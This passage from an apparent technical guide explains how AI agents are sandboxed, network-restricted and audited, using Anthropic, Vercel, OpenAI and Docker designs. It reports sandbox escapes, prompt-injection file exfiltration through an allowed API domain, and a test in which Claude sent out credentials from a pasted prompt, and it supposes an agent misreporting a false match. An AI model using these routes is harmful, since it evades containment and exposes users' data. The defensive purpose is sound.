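A process sandbox restricts an ordinary running program. On Linux, bubblewrap uses namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a program its own view of the files, processes and network. If that view leaves out a folder, the program has no path to it. Seccomp, another Linux feature, blocks whole types of system call, which also keeps the program from reaching flaws in the kernel code that handles them. On a Mac, Seatbelt makes the kernel check each operation against a written profile.

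Seccomp is less suited to rules about particular files. A program gives the kernel the memory address of a file's name, and it could change the name after a check but before the kernel uses it. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a process sandbox that avoids this race by leaving file rules to Landlock, a part of the Linux kernel whose checks such a change can't bypass.

Containers use namespaces too, but they add a packaged set of files, so the code appears to run on its own small Linux system. The code's system calls still go to the host's kernel. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* rates a container's strength as dependent on its setup. Docker blocks about 44 system calls by default, and an administrator can block more, make the container's files read-only, cut off its network and cap its memory. The 2026 study *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox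 Escape* found that leading models reliably escaped from containers with common configuration mistakes.

gVisor places a substitute kernel between the code and the real one. It runs in user space, meaning that it's an ordinary program without the kernel's control of the hardware, and it handles most system calls itself. An attacker would have to find a flaw in gVisor first, and would then have only limited access to the host's kernel.

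A virtual machine (VM) runs its own complete kernel. A program called a hypervisor uses processor features to isolate this guest system from the host. It also provides simulated devices, such as a disk, and flaws in the code for these devices can let an attacker escape to the host. Anthropic therefore warns that a VM isn't automatically safer than gVisor. A microVM such as Firecracker omits devices that the agent's code doesn't need, so it starts faster and leaves fewer devices for an attacker to exploit.

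Wang and Zheng say their process sandbox can't stop attacks that exploit kernel flaws, and they recommend a microVM for running hostile code from many customers on one machine. Prasakis (2026) notes in *SideKernel* that Amazon's cloud business and several companies that host agents already use microVMs for untrusted code. The reconciliation agent belongs to a single company, but it opens spreadsheets from outsiders and runs code that nobody has reviewed. A microVM would give it its own kernel, which would be worth having if the overhead is low.

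### Start-up time and overhead

Wang and Zheng timed a trivial command on an ordinary workstation. Their sandbox added about 5 milliseconds, for a total of about 6. Docker took about 44 times as long, or roughly a quarter of a second. They also list about 30 milliseconds for bubblewrap, 100 for Firecracker and 200 for gVisor, but didn't measure them. Anthropic's guide lists under 125 milliseconds for Firecracker, with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. If the reconciliation agent started a new Docker container for each of 40 commands, it would lose about ten seconds. It could avoid most of that delay by keeping one container open for the whole task.

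Loading the software that the agent's code depends on can take far longer. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) built a container with three common Python packages and started it on a machine that had no copy of it. The container took 17.4 seconds to be ready, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the packages.

A snapshot, which is a saved copy of a sandbox's memory after the packages have loaded, avoids most of the wait. Loading one of the three packages from disk took between 2.74 and 7.28 seconds, whereas restoring a snapshot that already contained it took between 0.29 and 0.42. The difficulty is knowing what to put in the snapshot. In 30.8% of the 6,833 agent sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues examined, the agent called for new packages after its first step. A snapshot of everything would be slow, because restoring takes longer as the snapshot grows. Their measurements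 fit

start-up time ≈ 0.32 s + 0.0031 s × snapshot size in MB + time to load any missing packages.

A 32 MB snapshot with nothing missing would be ready in about 0.42 seconds, while a 2,000 MB snapshot would take about 6.5 seconds if the same linear relationship holds at that size. *Readie* keeps a set of small snapshots and picks the one with the lowest total startup time for each program. With the same amount of storage, it started 3 to 22 times faster than existing methods.

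Once the code is running, the overhead depends on how often it makes system calls. According to Anthropic's guide, gVisor barely slows pure calculation, but simple system calls take about twice as long, and a program that constantly opens and closes files can run 10 to 200 times slower. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a set of agents in healthcare, reports smaller slowdowns. Reading files from start to finish took 20–40% longer, and each new connection took an extra 2 to 5 milliseconds, compared with 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for a single response from the model.

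*Airlock* (2026) ran an agent in a confidential VM, whose memory the host can't read. Time spent on the machine itself rose by 33%, from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds per task. The whole task took only 7% longer, 91.4 seconds instead of 85.7, because here too the agent spent most of the time waiting for the model. The reconciliation agent would probably also slow down only slightly, since it reads a few spreadsheets at a time, but an agent that compiles a large program might slow down more.

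Sandboxes also take effort to set up. In a survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of the 68 people who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. Respondents complained about installing sandboxes and moving files in and out. Prasakis recruited them through professional contacts, a start-up community and a university course, and treats the answers as anecdotal. Sandboxing also varies between coding agents. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that the most work had gone into the sandbox for OpenAI's Codex and that Claude Code's was optional. Another agent, Aider, ran commands directly on the user's machine.

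### Which files the code can reach

The reconciliation agent needs some of the company's files. An administrator can mount a folder, which makes it appear inside the sandbox while the rest of the disk stays hidden. The administrator could mount the suppliers' statements as read-only and add an empty folder for the results.

Read-only access stops the agent from changing the statements, but not from disclosing them. Project folders often contain passwords and keys in settings files, so Anthropic suggests leaving those files out, or copying in only the files the task needs. Its desktop agent Claude Cowork has three modes for a mounted folder: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deletion. The no-delete mode guards against a careless clean-up, but the agent can still replace a file's contents with nonsense.

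An overlay gives better protection. The agent appears to edit the files, but its changes go into a separate layer, which a person can inspect before applying or discarding it. Wang and Zheng's sandbox does this for individual commands. It can undo a command's changes to files but can't recall messages the command has already sent over the network.

Links can defeat these limits if the software checks paths in the wrong order. A symbolic link is a small file that points to another location. Suppose the agent may use the folder `/statements`, and inside it is a link named `march` that points to `/payroll`. If the agent requests `/statements/march/salaries`, a checker that looks only at the text sees a path that starts with `/statements` and allows it. The operating system then follows the link and opens the payroll file. The checker has to resolve the link first and then test the result:

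resolve(`/statements/march/salaries`) = `/payroll/salaries`, which is outside `/statements`, so refuse.

The link must also stay the same between the check and the opening of the file. Otherwise a program could point the link at a harmless file for the check and at the payroll file afterwards.

Each step of a task can run in its own sandbox. Wang and Zheng connect the sandboxes with pipes, which carry one program's output to the next. For example, the company could run the program that opens the spreadsheets without network access. That program would pass only a list of totals to a second program, which can connect to the ledger but can't open the spreadsheets.

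### Keeping credentials outside

The second program needs a credential for the ledger, but the credential doesn't have to be in the sandbox. Anthropic points out that nobody can extract a credential that never entered, whether the threat is the user, the model or an outside attacker. The usual method is to run a proxy, a program that relays requests, outside the sandbox:

1. The agent's program requests the March entries from the ledger through the proxy, without a credential.
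2. The proxy checks the request against its rules, for example that it goes to the ledger and only reads.
3. If the request passes, the proxy adds the company's ledger key and forwards it.
4. The ledger replies through the proxy, which can also log the exchange.

Encryption complicates the second and third steps. Most services accept only encrypted connections, and a proxy can't inspect or add anything to a message it can't read. The administrator can make the sandbox accept the proxy's certificate, so the proxy can decrypt each request and encrypt it again. Alternatively, the agent can call a tool that runs outside the sandbox and makes the authenticated request. This avoids the decryption but requires a tool for each service.

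Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a proxy of this kind for Git, which programmers use to store and share versions of code. The web version of Claude Code runs in a sandbox that contains only a narrow credential for the proxy. When the agent tries to publish a change, the proxy checks details such as whether the change is going to the branch (the line of development) that the user configured. If the checks pass, the proxy attaches the real credential and sends the change to GitHub, which hosts the code.

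If only the proxy holds a key, a hijacked agent can't steal the key but can still use it through the proxy, so the proxy's rules need to be as narrow as the agent's tool policy.

### Anthropic's three designs

In May 2026 Anthropic described how it contains Claude in three products. Willison (2026) welcomed the account because makers rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly, and without that detail it's hard to know how far to trust one.

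**A temporary container on a server.** When Claude runs code in the chat product claude.ai, it does so in a gVisor container on Anthropic's machines rather than on the user's computer. Anthropic still has the older problem of protecting its servers from the code and its customers from one another. The container also takes time to start, its files disappear when the session ends, and the agent can't access the user's disk. The design would suit the reconciliation agent if someone uploaded the statements each month, but not a programmer whose project spans thousands of files.

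**A process sandbox on the user's computer.** Claude Code works directly on a developer's machine. To reduce its approval prompts, Anthropic added a sandbox that uses Seatbelt on Macs and bubblewrap on Linux. Commands inside it can write only to the project folder, and they have no network access by default. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%.

Much of that reduction follows from the design, because a command that stays within the boundary no longer needs approval. Fewer prompts should reduce approval fatigue, but the figure doesn't measure whether developers read the remaining 16 more carefully.

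This sandbox starts quickly and needs no container, but it leaves more exposed than the other two designs. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* says that commands can read most of the computer by default, though users can block specific folders. The sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, while permission rules govern Claude's built-in file tools. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it, unless an administrator has changed that setting. Claude can also ask to run a blocked command outside the sandbox, so the design depends on a user who understands shell commands well enough to judge the request. These choices keep the product usable, but *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) makes the general point that sandboxing works only if it covers every relevant effect.

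Anthropic built Claude Cowork for office workers, who can't be expected to judge whether a shell command is safe. Its code runs in a virtual machine (VM) on the user's computer, with its own Linux kernel. By Anthropic's account in May, the only host files visible inside the VM were the user's chosen workspace folder and Claude's settings folder. The user's credentials stay in the computer's own password store, and the VM receives a limited token that Anthropic can revoke separately. The user has to wait for a full VM to boot, and the employer's security software can't monitor activity inside it.

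At first, Cowork's agent loop ran inside the VM too. This had a security advantage, because no program outside the VM had the authority to exempt a command from the sandbox's rules. Claude Code has such a program, and a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's click can get it to run a command outside the sandbox. But whenever Cowork's VM failed to start, the whole product stopped working, and Claude couldn't help the user find the fault. Anthropic therefore moved the loop out of the VM and left code execution inside.

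The VM still confines the code that Claude runs, so Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal. But other tools also run outside the VM. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* explains that in local sessions Claude reads and writes files in connected folders, fetches web pages and uses local MCP servers directly on the user's device. The application's own permission checks limit these actions, so a mistake in those checks matters more than it did when the VM enclosed everything.

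Separating the loop from the code also has advantages on servers. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* lists three problems with putting both in one container. The container has to start before the model can run, the agent's code shares that container with the credentials, and the whole run is lost if the container fails.

By October, Cowork had moved its sessions to Anthropic's servers by default, with the loop and the code together in a temporary sandbox. Local sessions remained only for existing desktop installations. Tokens for connected services stay outside the sandbox. If a task needs a file from the user's computer, the request goes through the desktop app, which allows access only to folders the user has connected. Running sessions remotely keeps the agent's code off the user's machine, but any local file that Claude opens goes to Anthropic's servers.

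### Where sandboxes fail

In July, researchers at Accomplish AI reached files across a Mac from inside the VM used by the local version of Cowork, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*. They combined a flaw in the VM's kernel with a shared folder that exposed far more of the host than the user had chosen. The attack didn't require a hypervisor failure, because the VM already had a path to the host's files and only the guest's kernel blocked it. Anthropic had described six isolation mechanisms around the VM, two of which would still work if an attacker took full control of the guest. An administrator comparing sandboxes should therefore check which limits are enforced outside the guest, as well as whether the guest has its own kernel.

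Software can also act on a hostile file before any boundary is in place. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of this problem in Claude Code. Claude Code read a project's settings at startup, before asking the user whether to trust the folder, and those settings could run commands. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading or running anything from the project. The company now advises developers to treat a newly opened folder like a request from the internet.

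Files can also carry an attack from the sandbox to the host. The chip maker NVIDIA recommends blocking writes outside the workspace because some files there, such as a shell's start-up file, run automatically. But files inside the workspace can have the same effect. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), from the company Pillar Security, reports seven ways to escape the sandboxes of the coding tools Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent followed its sandbox's restrictions but wrote something that a trusted program outside later ran or loaded. Programmers' tools routinely run or load project files because these often contain instructions for building and testing the code.

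The makers have fixed five of the seven findings. Google, which makes Antigravity, judged the two findings in that product difficult to exploit. Pillar sells a product that monitors this kind of handover, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but the fixes suggest the makers took most of the findings seriously.

One remedy is to protect the risky files individually. *Harness Engineering* found that Codex keeps certain configuration folders read-only even inside a folder the agent may edit. This protects only those folders, and a new extension may trust a file outside them. Cohen and colleagues also recommend running the helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent and requiring approval when an agent creates a file that will trigger automatic actions.

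Office files carry a similar risk. The reconciliation agent could produce a spreadsheet containing a macro, which is a small program stored in the document. If the accounts manager opens the spreadsheet and lets the macro run, it runs outside the sandbox with the manager's authority. The company could have the agent return only supplier names and amounts, and use a trusted program to build the spreadsheet from them.

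An agent can still do harm inside a sandbox that works perfectly. The reconciliation agent could overwrite last month's results, or report that a supplier's statement matches the ledger when it doesn't. A backup or an overlay can restore a damaged file, but only if someone notices the damage, and a false match is hard to notice because it looks like a real one. The company can limit the possible harm by giving the agent a copy of one month's statements instead of the folder of every year's originals.

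## Controlling what leaves the sandbox over the network

Code can do harm without breaking out of its sandbox if it has an open network connection. Suppose malicious instructions in a spreadsheet hijack the reconciliation agent, which runs in a flawless microVM with unrestricted internet access. The agent can't access the host computer, but it can send the suppliers' statements to any server, probe the company's other machines or attack other people's websites. Egress control addresses these risks by setting rules on what may leave the sandbox over the network. Tuttle (2026) argues for it in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, written on behalf of Vercel, a cloud company that sells sandboxes.

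Network limits and file limits depend on each other. Anthropic explains that without network limits, a hijacked coding agent could send out the keys a programmer uses to log in to other machines. Without file limits, the agent could tamper with the system to gain network access.

The invoice assistant doesn't run code of its own, but the company can still put it and its tools in a sandbox so that a faulty tool can't send data somewhere unexpected. If the harness runs in the sandbox too, the assistant has to reach three outside services: the mail server, the ledger and the provider of its language model.

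### One request on its way out

Suppose the assistant adds invoice 4071 to the ledger, which a software firm hosts on the web. In a design like Vercel's, the request goes through five steps.

1. **Name lookup.** The ledger tool has the service's name but needs a numeric address to connect to. It sends the name to a DNS (Domain Name System) server, which returns the address. The query is itself a message that leaves the sandbox, so a sandbox that blocks connections but permits lookups still has a way out. Vercel's firewall applies the same list of domains to lookups as to connections.

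2. **Redirection to a proxy.** The tool tries to connect to that address, and the host computer redirects the connection to a proxy or firewall outside the sandbox, where the agent's code can't alter it.

3. **Allowlist check.** The ledger encrypts its connections with TLS (Transport Layer Security). The tool's opening message under TLS includes the name of the server in readable form. The proxy compares this name with the allowlist, and the numeric address with any ranges the administrator has listed. According to Vercel, its firewall rejects a forbidden destination at this point, before the sandbox has transmitted any data.

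4. **Encryption.** If the destination passes, the tool and the ledger agree on keys, and the proxy relays encrypted data between them.

5. **Destination.** The ledger decrypts the request, checks the assistant's token and adds the entry. The proxy has no control over what the ledger does with the data afterwards.

@cramforce, Vercel's chief technology officer, explained why the company's firewall checks the server name. A program can bypass a DNS filter by connecting directly to an IP address. An IP address filter is too coarse, because one address can serve many domains. A web proxy handles only web traffic, and programs have to be set up to use it. The server name is available for anything that uses TLS, including many databases. Docker is stricter. It sends web traffic through a proxy and blocks direct connections over other protocols, which closes more routes but breaks programs that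 connect directly to an outside database.

### What the proxy can read

| Information | Without decrypting | With decrypting |
|---|---|---|
| Server name and numeric address | Yes | Yes |
| Time and amount of data | Yes | Yes |
| Method (whether the request fetches, adds or deletes something) | No | Yes |
| Path (which part of the service it addresses) | No | Yes |
| Account or token | No | Yes |
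| Contents | No | Yes |

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in proxy allows or blocks connections based on the requested hostname and doesn't decrypt traffic. Such a proxy could show that the assistant had contacted the ledger, but not whether it had added an entry or deleted a hundred. It also can't verify the hostname. Anthropic warns that a program may sometimes get past the filter through domain fronting, which hides the real destination behind an allowed name.

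The proxy can read the rest only if the sandbox accepts its certificates, as with the credential proxies described earlier. Vercel's firewall decrypts traffic only for domains whose rules require it. This is sensible, because anyone who breaks into a proxy that decrypts everything can read every invoice and password that passes through it. The firewall also creates a separate certificate authority for each sandbox and discards it when the sandbox stops.

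### From no network to open access

An administrator can choose among several levels of access. For the invoice assistant, they compare as follows.

| Setting | Effect on the assistant's work | Where a hijacked assistant could send invoices |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Works only if the model and tools run outside the sandbox | Nowhere directly |
| Internal copies | As above, but it can also install software and look up stored data | The server that holds the copies |
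| Allowlist of destinations | Works fully | Any account at the mail, ledger or model provider |
| Allowlist with rules on methods and accounts | Works until a provider changes its interface | The company's own accounts, and whoever those accounts can reach |
| Open access | Works fully | Any address on the internet |

The first setting is practical more often than it may seem. OpenAI keeps the network off by default for commands that Codex runs on a programmer's own computer. A harness outside the sandbox could handle the invoice assistant's model calls, mailbox and ledger, leaving only the software that reads scanned invoices inside. But the outside tools would then have network access, so their tool policy would have to limit what they send.

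Agents that need software or reference data can use internal copies instead of connecting to the internet. A mirror is a server inside the company that holds approved packages. A cache fetches packages from the internet when a program first requests them. The cache is easier to maintain, but a flaw in it can give the sandbox access to its internet connection. GitLab (2026) describes an incident in which an OpenAI agent got out through a package proxy in this way. Copying a fixed set of files into the sandbox before the agent starts avoids this risk, but the files go out of date.

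OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes the allowlists in the cloud version of Codex. A user can start with an empty list, a ready-made list of sites that programmers download software from, or every domain. The user can also restrict requests to the methods GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which are meant for fetching information, not changing it. This restriction suits an agent that only reads documentation, but it would stop the invoice assistant from working, because adding a ledger entry normally uses POST. A program can also still send data out under this restriction by putting it in the address of a page it requests.

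Separate rules for each service suit the assistant better. The company could permit POST requests to the part of the ledger that accepts new entries and refuse every other request there. Once Vercel's firewall has decrypted a request, it can apply such rules based on the request's path, method and other details.

Open access remains common, partly because some products start with it. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* lists unrestricted internet access as the default, with a deny-all mode and custom rules as alternatives. Claude Code's sandbox denies unlisted domains, but Anthropic notes that the sandbox is off by default. Unrestricted access also lets harmful material in. Willison reproduces a warning from OpenAI that covers prompt injection and malware as well as leaked code and secrets. He considers it sensible that OpenAI turns internet access off by default in cloud Codex and lets users who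 want it set an allowlist.

### An allowed domain grants everything behind it

An allowlist looks like a list of places, but each entry also gives the agent every function available there. Let *D* be the set of allowed domains, *F*(*d*) the functions that domain *d* offers, and *A*(*d*) the accounts an agent could use there. The agent's reach over the network is then

{(*d*, *f*, *a*) : *d* ∈ *D*, *f* ∈ *F*(*d*), *a* ∈ *A*(*d*)}.

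The allowlist limits only *D*. If the ledger service offers 40 functions and the assistant needs two, the other 38 remain available. An attacker can also enlarge *A*(*d*) by opening an account at the same service. The ledger firm may serve thousands of customers from a single domain, and a proxy that checks only the server name can't distinguish a request to the company's account from a request to anyone else's.

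The Decoder reported that the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated this kind of file leak in Claude Cowork in January 2026, days after the product's launch. An allowlist restricted which domains Cowork's virtual machine could reach, but Willison (2026) pointed out in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that it included the address of Anthropic's own API, the interface through which programs use Claude.

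Cowork needed that address to function, but the address also accepts file uploads from any customer with a valid key. Hidden instructions in a document led Claude to upload the user's files to an attacker's account. The virtual machine was not breached. The proxy let the upload through because the destination was on Anthropic's allowlist, and nothing checked whose account received the files.

Anthropic used to treat the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant". To fix Cowork, it added a proxy that intercepts traffic to the API and passes only requests carrying the session's own token, so a request with an attacker's key is rejected. This reduces *A*(*d*) to one account, and files that Claude uploads go only to the user's account. The proxy also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's server fetch something for the sender,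 because those headers could have turned an approved server into a relay.

Anthropic put this proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's, and only the machine that sends the request has that information. But the check then runs inside the environment it restricts, so an attacker who gained full control of the virtual machine could probably get around it. Researchers did exploit a flaw in the machine's kernel in July. A proxy on the host, just outside the virtual machine, should also be able to identify where a request came from and would be harder to tamper with. Vercel runs its firewall on the host for this reason.

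The same fix would work for the invoice assistant. The company's proxy could remove any credential from a request to the ledger and insert the company's own, so even a request made with an attacker's key would go to the company's account. Some providers make this simpler by giving each customer a separate hostname, so that an ordinary domain rule can match one account without decrypting the traffic, as Vercel's rules can for a single storage bucket (a customer's named cloud storage space).

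Even with account rules, the assistant can email anyone from the company's own mail account, so its tool policy has to fix the recipient. Code-sharing sites are harder to control because anyone can publish on them. Anthropic and Docker both warn that allowing a domain as broad as github.com may let an agent leak data through it. A programmer can't simply remove GitHub from the list of allowed domains, so the rules have to specify which projects and actions are allowed, as Anthropic's Git proxy does.

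### When the request comes from the user

In February 2026, Anthropic tested an attack that reached the agent through the user's own prompt rather than a hostile document. During an internal exercise, a researcher emailed an employee what looked like an ordinary request for help, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt read like routine instructions, but one step told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent out the credentials 24 times.

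Classifiers that look for departures from the user's intent had nothing to detect, because the user had made the request. Anthropic observes that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same. Developers could train a model to be warier of sending credentials, but some legitimate jobs involve moving them. The result comes from a single well-made prompt, so it is weak evidence of how often such deceptions succeed in general, though an attacker needs only one success.

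Limits in the environment apply regardless of intent. If the agent can't open the folder with the credentials, it can't send them. If the proxy refuses unlisted destinations, a request to one fails whether it came from an attacker, a deceived employee or the model itself. Using both limits is safer, because the employee may have other secrets in files the agent needs, and the attacker may find an allowed service that accepts uploads.

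However, this limit works only if the deceived user can't lift it. When a sandboxed command needs a new domain, Claude Code normally asks the user to approve it, and an employee who trusted the email enough to paste in its prompt would probably approve the domain too. In auto mode, a classifier reviews the domain instead, so the limit again depends on a model's judgement. An administrator can prevent both by locking the list to centrally managed domains, but the lock covers only commands run inside the sandbox.

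### Where the filter itself fails

A network filter can only block traffic that passes through it. Claude Code's allowlist, like its sandbox's file limits, doesn't cover the built-in tools, so the web page fetching tool follows separate permission rules. Local MCP servers run with the user's full access, and an administrator can exclude particular commands from the sandbox, which lets them skip the proxy. Anthropic's remedy is to run all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine, so that one boundary encloses everything. For the invoice assistant, this means putting the mail and ledger tools behind the same proxy as the rest.

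A bug can also make an allowlist let through traffic it should block. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes one, since fixed, in the software behind Claude Code's sandbox. A policy that named no allowed domains should have blocked all traffic, but the software didn't properly enforce it, so code in the sandbox could have reached the network. A company can catch such errors by trying to reach a forbidden address from inside the sandbox before giving the agent any data and after each update.

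Up to May, Anthropic had found widely used components such as gVisor and the hypervisors dependable, and the part that failed was the allowlist proxy it wrote itself. Other companies' network layers have had flaws too. In August, Vercel (2026) offered researchers up to $1 million in total for escaping its sandbox during a two-week contest. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that in October the start-up AIR disclosed a filtering flaw that could let an agent in Vercel's sandbox pass data to an unapproved server through an approved one. AIR said Vercel needed time to find a fix, and Vercel didn't immediately comment publicly. *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API Keys* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in December Docker fixed a flaw that could redirect API keys from its sandboxes to an attacker.

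Egress control is still useful despite these cases, because without it an attacker wouldn't need a flaw to get data out. But the cases make it unwise to leave data in the sandbox on the assumption that the filter will always work.

### What the protection costs

Strict rules take little work to set up for the invoice assistant. It deals with the same few services every day, so someone can write the list in an afternoon. Most of the work is maintenance. If the ledger firm moves to a new domain, the assistant stops working until an administrator updates the rule.

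The reconciliation agent is harder to restrict because it may need a new software package for an unfamiliar spreadsheet. Tuttle suggests changing the network rules as the work proceeds. The company could let the sandbox download packages before it contains any statements, then cut off the network, add the statements and run the agent's code. At the end, the company could briefly allow a connection to its results folder and nowhere else. A hostile package might get in during the first stage, but there would be no statements for it to steal. Once the statements were added, it could reach only the results folder. If the agent needed another package partway through, it would have to stop, or the company would have to start again in a fresh sandbox.

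An agent that researches new suppliers on the web would lose most of its value under a short allowlist, because nobody can list in advance the sites it will need. The company could give that agent open web access but keep invoices, contracts and credentials out of its sandbox. The agent could still visit a malicious page or reveal which suppliers the company was considering, but it couldn't disclose the prices in those invoices and contracts.

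Tight limits can also reduce the supervision an agent needs. Anthropic provides a ready-made container for Claude Code so that the agent can run without a person approving each action. A company that restricts both file and network access can let an agent work uninterrupted for hours, whereas with open access someone would have to watch what it sends.

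## Recording actions so that they can be traced

A company that lets an agent work unsupervised for hours needs a reliable way to find out later what it did. If a ledger shows a wrong total, someone has to work out which agent entered it, on whose authority and from which document. A log line such as "invoice account added an entry at 10:07" isn't enough for that.

### What a useful record holds

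Suppose a sub-agent of the invoice assistant enters invoice 4071 from Harlow Paper. A full record of that one tool call might look like this:

```
record            48213
time              3 March, 10:07:32
agent             invoice-entry sub-agent, configuration 12
running copy      certificate ending 9c41
model             name and exact version
acting for        accounts manager
delegation        manager > invoice assistant > sub-agent
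instruction       manager's task of 08:55, "enter today's invoices"
source            message 88, with a hash of the attached scan
tool call         add_entry("purchases", Harlow Paper, 4071, 7,400)
policy decision   allowed by the add_entry rule, policy version 6
result            saved as ledger entry 90155
```

If each record lists the agent, the running copy, the model and the person on separate lines, an investigator can search by any of the four kinds of identity that Otsuka and colleagues distinguish.

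The record also needs separate lines for the instruction and the source. The manager asked for the work, but a supplier wrote the email that shaped it, and anyone who suspects prompt injection has to find that email. The record can hold a hash of the scan instead of the whole file, because the hash lets an investigator confirm that the stored copy is the one the agent read.

### Tracing a wrong entry

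At the end of March, Harlow Paper's statement lists invoice 4071 at 1,400, but the ledger shows 7,400. The bookkeeper works backwards from the ledger:

1. Ledger entry 90155 carries the number of the record above. The tool call in that record has the amount 7,400, so the ledger stored what it received.
2. The delegation line leads to the sub-agent, the assistant and the manager. Nobody exceeded their authority, and the policy allowed the call because the amount was below 10,000.
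3. An earlier record shows what the scan-reading tool returned to the model, which was also 7,400. The model copied the figure correctly.
4. The scan attached to message 88 shows 1,400, with a smudged first digit. The scan reader made the mistake.

The bookkeeper can now correct the entry and check other invoices that went through the same version of the scan reader. If the tool had returned 1,400, the fault would have been the model's. If the scan itself had shown 7,400, the bookkeeper would have had to ask Harlow Paper. The bookkeeper couldn't have distinguished these cases with only a record of the ledger call.

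### Traces and spans

The bookkeeper's third step requires a link between the ledger call and the earlier scan reading. Monitoring software makes such links with traces and spans. A span is a record of one operation, with its start time, its end time and the identifier of the operation that started it. A trace is the set of spans that belong to one task, which together form a tree:

```
invoke_agent   invoice assistant            10:07:02 - 10:07:34
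  execute_tool   read_message               10:07:03 - 10:07:04
  invoke_agent   invoice-entry sub-agent    10:07:06 - 10:07:33
    execute_tool   read_scan                10:07:08 - 10:07:15
    chat           model call               10:07:16 - 10:07:31
    execute_tool   add_entry                10:07:32 - 10:07:33
```

All six spans carry the same trace identifier. If the harness passes that identifier to the ledger with the call, the ledger's spans can be added to the same tree.

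OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, sets common names for the fields in spans so that different products can read each other's traces. Its conventions for agents are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, listed the versions up to May. Version 1.37 renamed the field that identifies the model's provider, 1.39 added conventions for MCP, and 1.41 added spans for whole workflows. The project had no public timetable for a stable version. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June. On 21 August, that repository still marked them as "Development" and had no official release.

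OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* tells developers whose tracing code uses version 1.36 or earlier of the conventions to keep that version as the default and offer the newest as an option. This avoids breaking existing dashboards, but two tools in one company may then use different names for the same field. A search for the provider under its new name would miss every span that uses the old one. To find them all, the company can record the convention version with each trace and translate old names before it searches.

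Default settings can also omit what an investigator needs. According to OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, debugging a bad model response usually means reading the prompt and the answer, but standard conventions leave out such sensitive text by default. A trace without content would show that `add_entry` ran for one second and succeeded, but not that the amount was 7,400. Monitoring systems also often keep only a sample of traces to save space. A sample is enough to find slow services, but a company can't trace a wrong entry if it discarded the spans for that entry.

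### Making changes to the log detectable

Someone who wants to hide an action may edit its record afterwards. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. Let *e*(*i*) be record number *i*, let *H* be a hash function, and let ‖ mean joining two pieces of data. Each record gets the value

*h*(*i*) = *H*(*h*(*i*−1) ‖ *e*(*i*)).

If someone changes the amount in record 48213 from 7,400 to 1,400, the record's hash no longer matches the stored one. Each hash depends on the one before it, so every later hash stops matching too. Deleting or inserting a record in the middle has the same effect.

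However, anyone who controls the whole log can change a record and recalculate all the later hashes in seconds. They can also cut records off the end, and the remaining chain will still be valid. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, describes an authorization gateway with this kind of log and acknowledges that the log can't reveal a complete rewrite unless someone stores the latest hash elsewhere. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) also points out that outsiders still have to trust the operator if the operator keeps the log in its own systems.

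The remedy is to anchor the log, which means regularly giving its latest hash to an outside party. A timestamping service can sign the hash with the time, or the company can publish it in a public log. The hash reveals nothing about the invoices. If the company anchors its log every hour, an insider can still rewrite records added since the last anchor undetected, but not older ones.

Checking one old record against a hash chain is slow, because the auditor needs every record from there to the last anchored hash. A Merkle tree shortens the work by combining hashes in pairs. For four records it has the following values:

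*a* = *H*(record 1), *b* = *H*(record 2), *c* = *H*(record 3), *d* = *H*(record 4)

*p* = *H*(*a* ‖ *b*), *q* = *H*(*c* ‖ *d*)

root = *H*(*p* ‖ *q*).

The company anchors only the root. To prove that record 3 is in the log, it gives the auditor record 3, *d* and *p*. The auditor computes *c* from the record, then *q*, then the root, and compares the result with the anchored root. This proof contains two hashes, *d* and *p*, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a proof for one record among a million contains about 20 hashes. The auditor doesn't have to see any other supplier's invoices.

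*Right to History* (2026) proposes applying this method to agents' actions. It cites Crosby and Wallach's design for tamper-evident logs, in which the proof for a log of 80 million events was only 3 KB. The model for such logs is Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of the certificates websites use for encrypted connections. These logs can also prove consistency, meaning that today's log contains yesterday's records unchanged, with new ones added at the end.

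Neither structure can show that the company recorded every event, or that a record was true when someone wrote it. If the sub-agent adds a ledger entry and nothing logs it, the chain will still be valid. If the software logs 1,400 after sending 7,400, the hashes will preserve the false figure just as they would a true one. Whether the log is complete and accurate depends on what writes it.

### Who writes the record

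| Writer | What it can record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent and its harness | The instruction, the text the model read and the calls it requested | Code the agent runs may be able to alter or stop the log |
| The tool | The calls that arrived and what they changed | Has no information about why the agent made the call, or about other tools |
| An independent enforcement point | Every call sent through it, including refused ones, with the caller and the policy decision | Misses calls that take another route |

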